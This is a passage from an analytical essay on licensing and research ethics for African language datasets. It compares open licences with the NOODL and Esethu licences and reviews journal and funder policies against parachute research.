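Copyright, by contrast, has repeatedly hindered the groups' work. JW300, a collection of religious texts in more than 300 languages, was an important source for African translation research until its owner withdrew it. When researchers asked South Africa's public broadcaster for language data, they were told they would need a licensing deal first, because someone might sell the models they trained. Both restrictions limited African researchers, who had few other sources.

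Yet openness created a problem for the people who gave the data. In one Masakhane project, volunteers in East Africa donated recordings of their voices. The project released the recordings under CC BY-SA, an open licence that requires users to give credit and to share any adapted version on the same terms. A company could still build a product from the recordings and sell it to the people who had donated them. Okorie and Marivate quote an Igbo saying that it is easy to call for sharing when the goods are in someone else's bag.

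### Equal terms for unequal users

The case against giving everyone the same terms runs in three steps:

1. An open licence gives every user the same permission.
2. Users differ greatly in computing power, money and staff.
3. The richest users therefore gain most from the data and reach the market first.

Abebe and colleagues hold a mild version of this view and also worry that open data weakens national ownership. In *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, Okorie and Omino (2025) argue more strongly that treating unequal users as equals is itself unjust. The think tank Open Future has called the problem the "Paradox of Open" since 2020. Tarkowski (2026) develops that idea in *NOODL*, a report on the licence that Okorie and Omino designed, which places more requirements on users in rich countries. Mozilla commissioned the report and had supported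 the licence's development.

Open licences are designed to give everyone the same terms. Some Creative Commons licences forbid commercial use or require users to share their adaptations, but those conditions also apply to everyone.

The second step is hard to dispute. Tarkowski cites research showing that university teams are increasingly scarce in the areas of AI that need the most computing. Such gaps also exist within countries. At a panel reported in Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* (2025), the South African technology specialist Deshni Govender said that extraction within countries often happens "under the guise of the open collaboration concept".

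The third step combines two claims, and the evidence for both is thin. Olufemi and colleagues' results bear on the first, that the richest gain most. They trained two versions of one model on the same recordings, and the version about five times larger scored 31.5 against 35.0 (lower is better), so extra computing power improved accuracy only modestly. Their small model did beat Meta's large one, but only on the kind of spontaneous speech it had trained on. When people read aloud in six of the languages, Meta's model scored 31.4 and theirs 48.6. A company could also train Meta's model on the same data, as Google has done with its own Gemma 3n. Diack and colleagues report that Gemma 3n's error rate fell from 98 to 43.

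These are measures of accuracy, but a company can profit from a mediocre product if it has no competitors. Okorie and Omino offer two stories about who reaches the market first, based on years of conversations with African data scientists and entrepreneurs. In one, four researchers and their collaborators build a text collection in 20 languages, and their funder releases it under CC0. A technology giant then turns it into a translation tool that local schools and start-ups cannot afford. The story illustrates how openness could fail a community, but it is not evidence of how often that happens.

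Even if all three steps hold, the community isn't necessarily worse off. A school that can't afford the new tool had no tool before, and the speakers who can afford it have gained one. The community is worse off if the company's head start drives out a cheaper local product, as Tarkowski fears.

Okorie and Omino support their argument with a 2022 ruling by South Africa's Constitutional Court that copyright law could not require blind people to get permission for accessible copies as if they were in the same position as other readers. The ruling supports the principle that equal rules can be unfair. But it helped the disadvantaged group by removing a restriction, whereas Okorie and Omino would add one for the advantaged group. An added restriction can hurt the people it is meant to protect if the company stays away.

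### A laboratory and a company with the same recordings

A university laboratory might record 200 hours of speech in a regional language and release the recordings under an open licence, while planning to sell a speech recogniser to local businesses. A foreign company that already sells speech recognisers in 60 languages could download the recordings on the day of release.

The company trains its model in one month and spends three more adding the language to its product, so it launches in month 4. The laboratory needs two months for training, nine to raise money and five to build something customers can use, so it launches in month 16. There are 1,000 businesses willing to pay, and they stay with whichever supplier they sign with first. The company signs 700 of them before the laboratory launches. If the laboratory then signs half of the remaining 300, it has 150 customers, but it needs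 400 to cover its costs, so it closes.

Slower training accounted for only one of the twelve months by which the laboratory trailed. The other eleven came from raising money and from having no product to add the language to. The outcome also depends on the assumption that customers never switch. If customers could switch and half of all 1,000 eventually chose the local product, the laboratory would have 500 customers and survive.

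The speakers get a working product a year earlier than the laboratory could have supplied one, but they depend on a company that can raise the price once its competitor has gone.

### Do researchers share this fear?

The South African survey that Abebe and colleagues cite offers little evidence that many African researchers expect richer users of their data to get ahead of them. *Data Sharing Practices among Researchers at South African Universities* (Bangani and Moyo, 2019) draws on 129 usable replies from five universities, 98 of them from master's and doctoral students. About 7% of respondents worried about losing their scientific edge if they shared their data, compared with 30% in an earlier study at a Norwegian university. More had legal and ethical concerns (22%) or feared that others would misinterpret the data (15%) or misuse it (12%). About 30% had no concerns.

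The 19.4% who said they shared their data were about 25 people, and the figure is not very reliable. Nearly 26% said they shared data within their own team, which led Bangani and Moyo to suspect that some respondents had misunderstood the question. About 51% were willing to share. Most respondents were students, so the survey provides little evidence about senior researchers with large datasets, who have more to lose by sharing.

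Bangani and Moyo wanted funders to enforce their demands for open data, whereas Abebe and colleagues use the same survey to argue for less pressure. The answers give some support to both positions. More than three quarters of respondents relied on data others had created, so they would suffer if everyone withheld it. But only about 14% shared data outside their own institution. This fits Abebe and colleagues' observation that African researchers generally support sharing but are much less keen on open data, which goes to strangers.

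### Who chooses the licence

The researchers who make a dataset often have little say over its licence, because a team that depends on a grant can hardly refuse the funder's terms. South Africa's main research funder has told grantees since 2015 to put their data in an open repository. Other funders go further and specify the licence, usually CC BY or CC0. They have sensible reasons, since standard terms make datasets easier to combine and a file that anyone may copy can outlive the grant that paid for it.

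Lacuna Fund's *Intellectual Property Policy* (2020) lets grantees own the machine-learning datasets the fund pays for, but gives priority to release under CC BY. Ownership is worth less to a grantee who must permanently let everyone use the data. The 2023 revision adds CC BY-SA as a second choice and lets the fund's expert panels approve stricter terms, case by case, to protect privacy or prevent harm. Open release is therefore still the default, and a grantee who wants stricter terms has to argue for them.

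Commercial pressure narrows the choice of licence further. Okorie and Marivate explain that companies cannot use data with a non-commercial licence and dislike licences that require them to share whatever they derive from the data. Even a requirement to give credit can be awkward, because it reveals where the data came from and may expose personal information. A project that wants companies to use its data is then left with a licence that imposes no conditions.

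Creative Commons, the organisation that writes these licences, has accepted much of the criticism. Its *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context* (2026) states that the licences "cannot prevent extractive reuse once content is made open" and that funders' rules leave communities little choice. Creative Commons had itself worked with major funders to make CC BY or CC0 the standard, assuming that those terms suited all data. It now asks whether it should also use its influence to support licences that communities write themselves.

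This is a real concession, but it doesn't yet commit anyone to anything. The post deliberately reaches no conclusions, and it doesn't change funders' rules. Creative Commons is also developing CC Signals, a way for data holders to tell AI developers what they expect in return for the use of their data, and plans to test it publicly in 2027.

### Three middle courses

Abebe and colleagues want less pressure to open data, and guidelines that give African researchers enough time to use it first. Some funders already allow delayed release. The Moore Foundation's *Data Sharing and Intellectual Property Policy*, for example, accepts a delay when it protects a grantee's legitimate interests.

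A year of exclusive use would save the laboratory in the example. The company would get the recordings in month 12 and launch in month 16, the same month as the laboratory. With no customers signed in advance, each might win 500. But the speakers would wait a year longer for any product, and if the laboratory failed to raise its money, they would gain nothing from the delay. Exclusive periods also do little about a company that is willing to wait. They suit research papers better, because a team that publishes first keeps the credit after the period ends.

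A second option is to make users ask for access. Virologists do something close to this on a very large scale with GISAID, a database of virus genomes. Its users must register and accept conditions, such as crediting the laboratories that supplied the data. Van Noorden (2021) reported that hundreds of scientists wanted coronavirus genomes shared more openly, while others said GISAID's restrictions encouraged fast sharing and protected the suppliers. Countries kept using GISAID, and by January 2026 the average country had shared 90% of its coronavirus sequences only there (GISAID, 2026). That average gives Somalia, with 57 sequences, the same weight as France, with nearly 700,000, so it reflects the choices of small suppliers as well as large ones.

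GISAID's popularity suggests that data can be shared widely even with conditions on access, though habit and convenience may explain part of that popularity. Someone still has to decide who gets access, and Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* reports complaints that GISAID is opaque and has blocked some users arbitrarily.

Language projects have begun to require only companies to ask for permission. *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (2026) describes five collections that researchers, governments and charities may use freely, while commercial users need written consent. A Setswana dataset described in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) has similar terms. Such terms protect free research access better than requiring everyone to apply for access.

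The third proposal, support for infrastructure, leaves the data open and tries to reduce inequality among its users. If a funder paid the laboratory's costs in advance, the laboratory could skip nine months of fundraising and launch in month 7. By then the company, signing customers at the same rate as before, would have only 175. If the laboratory signed half of the remaining 825, it would have about 412, just enough to survive. The speakers would still get their first product in month 4.

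Abebe and colleagues recommend such support, as do Kabanda, Cengiz and colleagues after studying researchers in sub-Saharan Africa. Its weakness is that it needs continuous funding. It also does more to help people use data than to persuade them to share it, since only 5% of Bangani and Moyo's respondents cited a lack of resources as their concern.

### When a restriction shuts out local users

Restrictions meant for foreign companies also slow down local people. During an exclusive period, another Kenyan team has to wait as long as Google does. A start-up in Accra needs the same written permission from Ghana NLP as a multinational, and it is less able to withstand the delay. *The Esethu Framework* (2025) argues that open licences expose African developers to competition from better-equipped outsiders, but that closed licences can keep the data from African developers too.

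A restriction can also lead developers to leave a language out of new models. A company building a recogniser for 60 languages may drop the one whose terms require a negotiation, and data from related languages will not make up for the omission. When Olufemi and colleagues tested models on languages they had left out of training, neither the other languages nor a few examples supplied at the time of use could replace training on the language itself. It is unclear how often developers skip a language because of its licence, but when they do, its speakers are left with a model that works less well for them.

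Omino, whom Tarkowski quotes, answers that communities object only to the present form of openness, not to sharing itself. Tarkowski adds that some friction is useful, because a company that has to contact a community must at least recognise that it exists. This is persuasive for a language such as Dholuo, whose 5 million speakers in Kenya are a large enough market to justify a few meetings. A community of 50,000 speakers has much less bargaining power, and a developer who finds its terms inconvenient loses almost nothing by leaving its language out.

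## What do journals, funders and conferences require, and has it worked?

A community of 50,000 speakers has little that a foreign developer needs. Journals, conferences and funders have more leverage, at least over academics, who need publications and grants to keep their jobs. Since 2018, several have made rules about parachute research. Most of these rules suit researchers who travel to collect data, and most ask authors to explain their conduct but don't forbid anything.

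### Three codes behind the rules

The San are Indigenous peoples of southern Africa. In the 2000s, researchers from Britain and other rich countries took blood from San people in Namibia for genetic studies. According to *The Cape Town Statement on fairness, equity and diversity in research* (Horn, Alba and colleagues, 2023), the researchers did not always explain properly what the samples were for or agree to share any benefits.

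In 2017 three San groups in South Africa, the Khomani, the !Xun and the Khwe, issued their own research ethics code. According to Social Science Space (2017), the San wrote it themselves with help from the South African San Institute, as part of TRUST, a research ethics project funded by the European Union. The Namibian's *The San people of southern Africa* credits the code to academics as well as San leaders.

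The South African San Institute's *San Code of Research Ethics* (2017) requires researchers to approach the community before they start, explain the project and its funding in clear language, and let San people contribute at every stage. The San Council manages an approval process that runs from the first idea through publication. Benefits need not be money, and the code suggests training, joint research and jobs for translators. It also describes a common kind of dishonesty, in which researchers exaggerate their own lack of money to avoid offering anything. The San can refuse to work with an institution whose researchers break the code, and in extreme cases they may publish offenders' names in a "black book".

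These penalties matter most to researchers who will need San cooperation again. Someone who downloads recordings made ten years ago doesn't have to ask the San for permission. The penalty against institutions could still have some effect, because a computer scientist's misuse of San data might end fieldwork by anthropologists at the same university, but only if the San found out about it.

The TRUST project also produced a general code in 2018, originally called the Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings and now the TRUST Code. More than 50 people drafted it, including San leaders, staff of a Nairobi-based health organisation and members of an Indian ethics forum (TRUST, 2018). Under the code, researchers should seek approval from an ethics committee in the host country even if they already have it at home, and should get the community's assent where local custom requires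 it. They should also include local researchers "wherever possible" in designing the study, owning the data and writing the papers, though the code leaves them to judge what is possible. The article on benefit sharing covers biological materials and associated information, such as traditional knowledge, so it doesn't clearly apply to a collection of news articles or recorded speech.

The Cape Town Statement came out of a world conference on research integrity in May 2022. About 300 people from some 50 countries took part in discussions over 18 months. Earlier conferences had focused on issues such as fraud and reproducibility, and this one also covered unfair treatment of researchers in poorer countries. The change could matter in practice because many universities already have offices that handle research integrity complaints.

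*The Cape Town Statement on Fostering Research Integrity through Fairness and Equity* makes 20 recommendations, with no penalties for ignoring them. It recommends that journals question papers that use data from poorer countries but have no local authors, and "have a low threshold for rejecting such papers". It also recommends that funders pay local researchers directly, and notes that well-resourced researchers may gain disproportionately from reanalysing data that others have shared.

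### From an optional statement to a refusal

*PLOS ONE*, a large general science journal, once published a clinical trial with no local authors. Readers called for a retraction, but the journal had no policy under which to act. George Vousden, its deputy editor-in-chief, described the case at a conference session that Landis summarises in *Addressing Helicopter Research*.

PLOS, the journal's publisher, responded in September 2021 with a questionnaire for all its journals. PLOS's *Best Practices in Research Reporting* lists the conditions that trigger it, such as travel to another country or samples from one, and eLife later copied them. Editors can also request the form for any other paper. When announcing it, PLOS said the questionnaire asks authors who have no local colleagues on the paper to explain why. Editors and reviewers see the answers, according to Research Professional News' *Journals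 could ask authors to explain lack of local contributors*, but PLOS did not change its criteria for authorship. A team that gives a weak explanation therefore breaks no fixed rule, and the editors decide how to respond.

eLife adopted the policy in April 2023 with one difference that comes from its unusual way of publishing. It posts papers as reviewed preprints, and authors can stop there or go on to a final version. The form appears only alongside the final version, so readers never see it if the authors stop at the preprint.

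The *Nature* journals have a milder policy. Since May 2022 they have encouraged authors to supply an optional "Inclusion and Ethics" statement. Swaminathan (2024), in *Publication Integrity*, describes ten questions for authors to consider, such as whether the research is locally relevant, how they will share its benefits and whether a local ethics committee approved it. The journals also aim to include local or regional experts among their reviewers. This may be more useful than the statement, because it doesn't depend on authors volunteering anything.

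IOP Publishing, which publishes mainly physics, gives its editors more power. They check cover letters and acknowledgements for signs of local involvement, ask about any concerns, and may reject a paper if the answers are unsatisfactory.

*The Lancet Global Health* has the strictest requirements. Maina reports in *Countering helicopter research with equitable partnerships* that it will not consider a study conducted in a country unless at least one author is from that country. It has also introduced an Equitable Partnership Declaration, a detailed form about how the partners worked together, which it publishes as an appendix. *The Lancet* has a weaker rule. According to Horn and colleagues, it has started rejecting papers by outsiders who use African data without mentioning or acknowledging any African collaborator, so a line of thanks would apparently be enough to satisfy this rule.

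| Policy | What triggers it | Who checks | If there is no local author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature Portfolio | Authors choose to supply a statement | Editors and reviewers can read it | Nothing automatic |
| PLOS | Travel, foreign samples, Indigenous peoples or lands, artefacts, or an editor's request | Editors and reviewers | Authors explain why |
| eLife | The same | Reviewers, and readers of the final version | Authors may have to complete the form |
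| IOP Publishing | Research outside the authors' own country or community | Editors | Editors may ask questions and refuse the paper |
| *The Lancet Global Health* | A study conducted in a particular country | Editors | Refusal |

Rules on local authorship were rare among global health journals in 2022. That April, Rees, Sirna and colleagues checked the websites of 45 journals for *Authorship equity guidelines in global health journals* and found that eight had published criteria. They then wrote to the other 37, and three of the 22 that replied had internal guidelines. Of these 11 journals, three required a local author and eight only encouraged one. A few of the 15 journals that never replied may also have had unpublished rules.

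The count also predates the policies at the *Nature* journals and eLife. *Authorship reflexivity statements* (Taylor, Heinz and colleagues, 2024) lists six journals that by January 2024 had adopted some version of a "reflexivity statement", a published account of how a team shared its work fairly. It also reports that a seventh journal and the publishers PLOS and Cell Press had their own questionnaires.

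Nearly three quarters of the editorial staff at the 45 journals worked in rich countries. An editor in London or Boston may find it hard to tell whether a district hospital helped design a study or only supplied the patients. The journals with headquarters in poorer countries were no more likely to have a rule, but there were only four of them, so the comparison means little.

### What funders can do earlier

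Funders can set conditions before anyone collects data, whereas journals see a study after it is finished. Vousden acknowledged that by the time a manuscript arrives, the authors have missed their chance to work with the community. *PLOS ONE* sends its form even later, when it asks for revisions.

In August 2018, the European Commission became the first funder to adopt the TRUST Code, and Dutch, Polish and Estonian funders have followed. The Embassy of Good Science's *Trust Code Interactive Training* calls the code a "mandatory reference document" for anyone who receives EU research money. This is weaker than an inspection, because a grantee can refer to the code in a proposal and still run the project badly if nobody checks.

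Funders can also change who holds the budget. A partnership between European and African countries that pays for clinical trials sends about 60% of its grants directly to institutions in sub-Saharan Africa. In 2021 the US National Institutes of Health began a five-year, $74.5 million programme in African data science, led by African scientists. A team that controls the money is better placed to decide where the data is stored and who may use it. Journals cannot give a team that control by sending a questionnaire after the research is done.

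But funders' other demands can undo some of this. Horn and colleagues describe checks with hundreds of questions about how an institution is run, and many universities in poorer countries have too few lawyers and finance managers to answer them. Journals that want more African first authors may also be charging them too much to publish. The University of Cape Town produces about 3,300 articles a year, and its budget for publication fees covers about 120.

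### Has anyone's conduct changed?

There is evidence of how the policies have been used and received, but it is weaker than evidence of their effect. *PLOS ONE* had applied its policy to 2% of submissions when Vousden spoke, and he said that authors had responded positively. The *Nature* journals' representative at the same session said much the same about their guidance. But authors might welcome a form because it was easy to fill in rather than because it improved their project.

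Swaminathan reports that *npj Clean Water* received 14.3% more submissions from China after recruiting editorial board members from the country. This increase does not show that foreign teams treat local colleagues any better.

In January 2024, Taylor and colleagues were still interviewing authors to learn who had discussed the reflexivity statement and whether it had changed the choice of authors. They also planned to develop indicators for judging whether such statements make partnerships fairer. These are the right questions, but authors are not the most reliable judges of their own fairness, so the local colleagues' answers deserve the most weight.

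Counting papers with no local author before and after a journal adopts a policy against them would be a useful check, but it could easily mislead. Suppose a journal that publishes 100 such papers a year starts refusing them and publishes none the next year. If 60 of the 100 teams send their papers to another journal, at most 40 have changed anything, and some of those may have added a name at the last minute. Researchers would have to track the refused papers to other journals and find out what the new authors did. They would also need to compare journals without a policy, because local authorship might have been rising anyway.

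### What NeurIPS dataset papers disclose

Machine learning researchers usually publish at conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, opened a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021 and released a code of ethics in 2023. *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) reports that the code covers research with human participants, privacy, consent and harms to society, and that reviewers have separate guidelines on what to look for.

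For *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (2024), Wu, Ajmani and colleagues read 238 dataset papers from 2021 to 2023, so most came out before the code. Only 96 (40%) discussed ethics, possible harms or broader effects. These mostly discussed privacy, which usually meant removing names, faces or licence plates. The team found little discussion of fuller consent procedures or of what researchers owe to the people who contribute data.

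The papers also gave incomplete information about labour. Of the 41 that used crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay), 13 did not name the platform, so readers could not look into the working conditions. More than half of all the papers, 136, used existing data, and it was often hard to tell how the original collectors had chosen and processed it. Parachute research done by downloading data would fall in this group, but Wu and colleagues did not record whether anyone from the source community took part, so their review cannot show how common such research was.

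Bhardwaj and colleagues graded 60 datasets that had passed peer review in the same track against a checklist of 18 items. In the final batch of 30, the best-documented dataset met 86% of the minimum standards and the worst met 39%. The whole set was weak on ethical considerations and on recognising that data reflects the place and people it came from.

The team also cites a review of the impact statements in NeurIPS papers from 2021. Dataset creators tended to write that they could not control misuse and that preventing it was other people's responsibility. A journal that asks for a statement on local involvement can expect some similar replies.

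### A downloaded dataset and the questionnaire

Suppose three researchers in Zurich download 150 hours of Swahili speech that a Tanzanian university recorded and released under CC BY. They use a new method to train a speech recogniser that makes 10% fewer errors, and submit a paper to a journal with a policy like PLOS's.

The team in Zurich might never see the form, because they did not travel and a sound file is not obviously a "sample" in the way that a tube of blood is. Vousden described a different trigger, which is that the last or corresponding author comes from outside the country or community where the research took place. It is also unclear whether the team meets that condition, because they can say that the research took place in Zurich.

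Suppose an editor requests the form anyway and adds some of the *Nature* journals' questions. Asked why there are no local authors, the team says it used a public dataset and cited the people who made it. Asked whether a local ethics committee approved the work, it says one approved the original recordings. Asked how the community will benefit, it says it will give the model away. All three answers are true, and a busy reviewer would probably accept them.

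Readers of the published form would still learn that nobody in Tanzania had taken part. The *Nature* journals also ask whether authors have cited relevant local research, and a search might turn up a Tanzanian paper on coastal dialects that the team had missed.

Asking the question late also does less harm here than in fieldwork. Researchers cannot redesign a household survey after the interviews, but the Zurich team could send its recogniser's mistakes to Dar es Salaam, ask Swahili speakers which ones matter, and rerun the tests within weeks. A Tanzanian researcher who did that analysis and helped write it up would have earned authorship.

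The form would miss the students who transcribed the recordings, because the university probably didn't mention them when it published the dataset. It also wouldn't show whether the speakers had expected anyone to train a commercial recogniser on their voices. No editor could require the form from a company that built a product from the same files without writing a paper.

Authorship rules are even harder to apply to merged datasets. If the Zurich team had used 60 languages, requiring an author from every source country would have meant a very long author list, with perhaps very little for each person to do. Health researchers who pool data from many studies faced this problem years ago. In *Secondary analysis and participation of those at the data source*, a letter responding to the 2018 editorial against "parachutes and parasites", a group developing a data-pooling platform agreed that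 authorship policy had to evolve. For a 60-language paper, it might be fairer to require credit for each dataset's makers and a check by speakers of each language, and reserve authorship for those who shaped the study.

### Would journals just get token authors?

In 2010, researchers from a New York institution came to a large Ghanaian teaching hospital to study patients with HIV. Margaret Lartey, who ran the hospital's infectious diseases unit, described the visit at the session Landis reports. The researchers had no proposal or ethics clearance, and their claim that a provost had given permission was untrue. Patients spent four to five hours answering more than 200 questions, and the researchers refused to shorten the questionnaire. They went home within two weeks and then asked Lartey whether she wanted to be an author, which she declined.

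If she had said yes, the paper would have had a Ghanaian author and satisfied even *The Lancet Global Health* on that point. Rees and colleagues warn that strict rules may encourage this kind of token authorship and could even make inequity worse. The rules might do so by making an exploitative study look like a partnership to anyone who counts affiliations. Adding an author also doesn't change who chose the question or interpreted the results, and Smith made this objection to the authorship debate in 2018.

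Defenders of the rules reply that journals can ask for more than names. A reflexivity statement explains where the research question came from, why the team chose its design and how it decided who would be an author. To complete one, the New York team would have had to admit the truth or invent answers that Lartey could contradict in public. This safeguard is weaker when the local author depends on the foreign team for the next grant. A journal could help by writing to that author privately, but someone who fears losing a grant might still not answer frankly.

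Taylor and colleagues would rather teams discuss the statement while planning the study. If a junior researcher in Malawi knows that the journal will ask how the team chose its authors, they can use this to ask for a share of the analysis or writing, and so earn authorship. I find this the most convincing reply, but it works only if the team knows the rules before it starts, which is another reason for funders to ask the same questions.

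A requirement also gives local researchers some leverage, because they can refuse to cooperate. Under a strict rule, Lartey's refusal might have stopped the paper from appearing in that journal. But the visitors could have asked someone more junior who badly needed a publication.

Strict authorship rules can also hurt the people they are meant to help. Taylor and colleagues warn that being named as an author could expose drug users or undocumented migrants to prosecution, or put a local researcher at risk if the findings anger powerful people where they live. If a journal insisted on a named local author, the team would have to either endanger a colleague or publish elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues suggest describing such contributions anonymously, and say the local researcher should be fully involved in the decision.

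Fieldworkers can be hard to credit as authors because there may be too many to list easily, and some have no email address, which journals often require. Taylor and colleagues suggest that lead researchers set up email accounts for them, offer them a real part in the writing or credit them as a named group. At the very least, the paper should list them as contributors, so that a fieldworker who later applies for an academic post can prove that they did the work. The makers of a machine-learning dataset could likewise list the people who record and transcribe speech for it, which would take about a page.

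## How do licences that favour the source community work?

A dataset's licence applies to any company that downloads the data, even one that publishes nothing and so never has to answer a journal's questions. Open licences give every user the same terms. Since 2024, African lawyers and computer scientists have written two licences that impose stricter terms on some users than on others, depending largely on where the users are based.

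The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, or NOODL, came first. Okorie and Omino designed it with colleagues in South Africa and Kenya and launched it in Dakar in September 2024, according to CIPIT's project page. Omino explains in a February 2025 talk, *Licensing African Datasets to ensure support for Research and AI*, that the name refers to building up a community.

### NOODL clause by clause

NOODL builds on a Creative Commons licence and keeps two of its usual conditions. The attribution clause requires users to keep the credits that the provider attached to the data. The share-alike clause requires anyone who shares an adapted version to release it under NOODL or a compatible licence. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a summary of the clauses, defines adapted material as anything derived from the data and modified in a way that needs the provider's permission. Whether a trained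 model fits that definition is unsettled, so developers can't be sure whether the share-alike clause applies to their models.

Under the NOODL licence, whether users must give something in return for data depends on their country. Tarkowski explains that a country counts as developing unless the World Bank classes it as high-income, and users in developing countries owe nothing. Everyone else must give the provider a benefit of the provider's choice before using the data, such as money, computing power, training or a part in building the product.

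Other clauses limit where the data may go. According to CIPIT, users in developing countries may distribute adapted data only within Africa and other developing countries. CIPIT's summary also mentions checking a recipient's location before exporting data to a richer country, so it is unclear whether the licence forbids exports or only controls them. It defines a recipient as a citizen and resident of a developing country, though it allows for others. Under that wording, a Kenyan student living in Berlin might not qualify, while the Nairobi subsidiary of an American company could try to claim the free terms.

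A user who breaks the terms loses the licence automatically, but gets it back by correcting the violation within 30 days. If a country becomes high-income, its users have five years to adjust before they are liable for infringement.

NOODL has no general ban on commercial use, but accounts differ on where users in developing countries may sell what they make. Okorie and Omino write that these users may sell only outside Africa and the developing nations, and "cannot sell products or outputs from the datasets to the members of their community". CIPIT describes the same limit, but Tarkowski does not mention it and says the licence relies mainly on benefit sharing rather than on broader restrictions on commerce.

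The accounts also disagree about developing countries outside Africa. In her 2025 talk, Omino said an African developer would get the data on CC0 terms and a Brazilian developer would get it under a Creative Commons licence, while a multi-million-dollar technology company would have to negotiate. Amnesty International Kenya's *Building Trust, Accountability, and Human Rights in East Africa’s Data Ecosystem* reports a later talk by Omino in which developing nations also had to share benefits. The licence text settles such questions in law, but many users will read only a summary.

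### Three users of the same recordings

One dataset released under NOODL is a collection of Dholuo speech from western Kenya. *DhoNam* (Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence, 2025) describes about 51 hours of recordings of 59 people reading sentences aloud. Suppose a laboratory in Nairobi, a start-up in Berlin and an AI company in China each want to use the recordings to build a speech recogniser.

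Kenya is not a high-income country, so the Nairobi laboratory pays nothing. It credits the contributors and releases any cleaned recordings it shares under NOODL. Renting computers in Ireland for the training could still cause trouble, because that sends the data to a high-income country, and it is unclear from the summaries whether this counts as an export. Selling the recogniser to clinics in the Kenyan city of Kisumu is a bigger problem because, according to Okorie and Omino, the licence forbids it. Since the licence is supposed to help local developers, the laboratory could reasonably expect the provider to agree to the sale, but it should get permission in writing.

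The Berlin start-up has to agree a benefit with the Maseno centre and deliver it before training begins. It might offer free use of the recogniser in Dholuo-speaking schools, or pay for a Kenyan engineer to join the project. It must then follow the attribution and share-alike clauses like everyone else. Okorie and Omino say that users outside the developing world have "the same obligation" as users inside it, plus the benefit, but they don't say whether that obligation includes the limit on sales. If it doesn't, the start-up could sell to the clinics in Kisumu while the Nairobi laboratory could not.

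The Chinese company gets the free terms, however large it is. In the World Bank's July 2026 classification, China's income per person was $14,230, below the high-income threshold of $14,375. A rise of about 1% would close that gap if the threshold stayed the same. But even if China became high-income in July 2027, the company would keep the free terms until 2032 because of the five-year grace period. Tarkowski criticises this result, since one would expect a licence that addresses concentrated power to treat American and Chinese companies alike.

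If the limit on sales applies, the Chinese company could sell its recogniser in Germany, where few people speak Dholuo, but not in Kenya. The limit would protect the Kenyan market from a powerful foreign competitor, but it would also close that market to Kenyan developers.

### How Dholuo contributors chose the licence

Lilian Wanzare, a computational linguist at Maseno University, led the work on DhoNam. Tarkowski reports that people who helped create the dataset took part in workshops to design the rules for sharing it, and decided to adopt NOODL. The centre at Maseno and CIPIT taught the community's representatives about intellectual property and how the available licences differed. The project then told each speaker which licence it would use and asked for consent. It recorded the speech in October and November 2025 and released it that December.

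Okorie, whom Tarkowski quotes, once asked workshop participants to choose a licence for an imagined dataset and found that many people in language technology used open licences without fully understanding them.

However, CIPIT had helped to write NOODL, and Mozilla had supported both the licence and the dataset. The contributors may well have chosen NOODL on its merits, but their choice would be better evidence of what Dholuo speakers want if their adviser had had no stake in the result. The 59 people who recorded sentences are also a tiny part of a language community of more than 4 million, and none was 60 or older.

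Choosing a benefit may be harder than choosing a licence. In *New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystems* (2025), a transcript of a panel at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum, Omino said that most of the communities she had spoken to wanted something lasting that everyone could use, and that royalties did not quite provide this. A community that has never seen a speech recogniser will also struggle to judge what access to its recordings is worth. Another panellist said that when organisers asked people what they wanted from AI, some answered that "it is just my language", but became interested once they heard what the technology might do for their children.

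The DhoNam page suggests apps for learning Dholuo, translation tools, scholarships and support for community projects that create jobs. But it only says that users from developed countries "are encouraged" to set up partnerships that bring such benefits, whereas NOODL requires a benefit before use. A start-up's lawyer could argue that the start-up owes no benefit because the provider hasn't named one. The page also forbids users from re-sharing the dataset, although NOODL lets users in developing countries pass it on to each other. The provider could fix both problems by rewriting the page.

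### Recording who contributed what

A provider that receives money has to decide who gets it. NOODL's designers offer a form for this, called the African Dataset Creation Split Sheet. According to the intellectual property blog The IPKat (2024), the idea comes from songwriting, where collaborators agree what percentage of a song each of them owns. Dataset makers would fill in the sheet at the start, listing each person's role and share, and different kinds of project could develop their own customary splits.

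Suppose 40 speakers, four transcribers, a linguist and a university make a dataset. They agree on 1% for each speaker, 5% for each transcriber, 10% for the linguist and 30% for the university. If the Berlin start-up pays €10,000, each speaker receives €100, each transcriber €500, the linguist €1,000 and the university €3,000.

The sheet also credits data collectors and transcribers by role, not just as "the team". Masakhane's authorship guidelines are similarly broad, and the community uses them to invite people to become authors for contributing data or lived experience as well as code or results.

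Agreeing the percentages early helps, since nobody yet knows how much money is at stake. But it means guessing how much each person will do, so the group would need a way to revise the sheet if, for example, one transcriber ends up doing most of the work. A university that employs the transcribers and controls the grant can also push for a larger share than it deserves, and the sheet would record that unfair share.

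Omino distinguishes the data community, which builds datasets, from the language community, which has kept the language alive. The split sheet can divide a payment among members of the data community, but it doesn't help Dholuo speakers who contributed nothing to the dataset. Only a shared benefit, such as a free translation tool, does much for the language community.

### Esethu draws the line around Africa

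Lelapa AI, a South African research laboratory, disagreed with NOODL's division between richer and poorer countries. According to Tarkowski, people there pointed out that power also differs within the Global South and argued for separating Africa from the rest of the world. The laboratory and its partners then wrote the Esethu licence, which draws on NOODL and the Kaitiakitanga licence, a Māori model of data guardianship.

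*The Esethu Framework* describes licensing terms that depend first on how the data is used and then on where the user comes from. Anyone in the world may use the data for research and other non-commercial purposes under a standard Creative Commons licence, which requires credit and share-alike. Commercial users must sign a separate agreement and pay a fee, though African companies only have to sign the agreement.

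The team had trouble defining an African company. A business qualifies if it is headquartered in Africa or has majority African ownership, and the team can grant waivers to diaspora organisations case by case. But another passage requires only that the largest shareholding be African, so a London company with 40% African ownership might qualify under that passage but not under the majority rule. The ownership test at least helps African founders who registered their companies abroad in order to attract investors.

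| User | Under NOODL | Under Esethu |
|---|---|---|
| Nairobi laboratory selling a product | No benefit owed; local sales uncertain | Commercial agreement, no fee |
| Berlin start-up selling a product | Benefit before use | Commercial agreement and fee |
| Chinese AI company selling a product | No benefit owed; local sales uncertain | Commercial agreement and fee |
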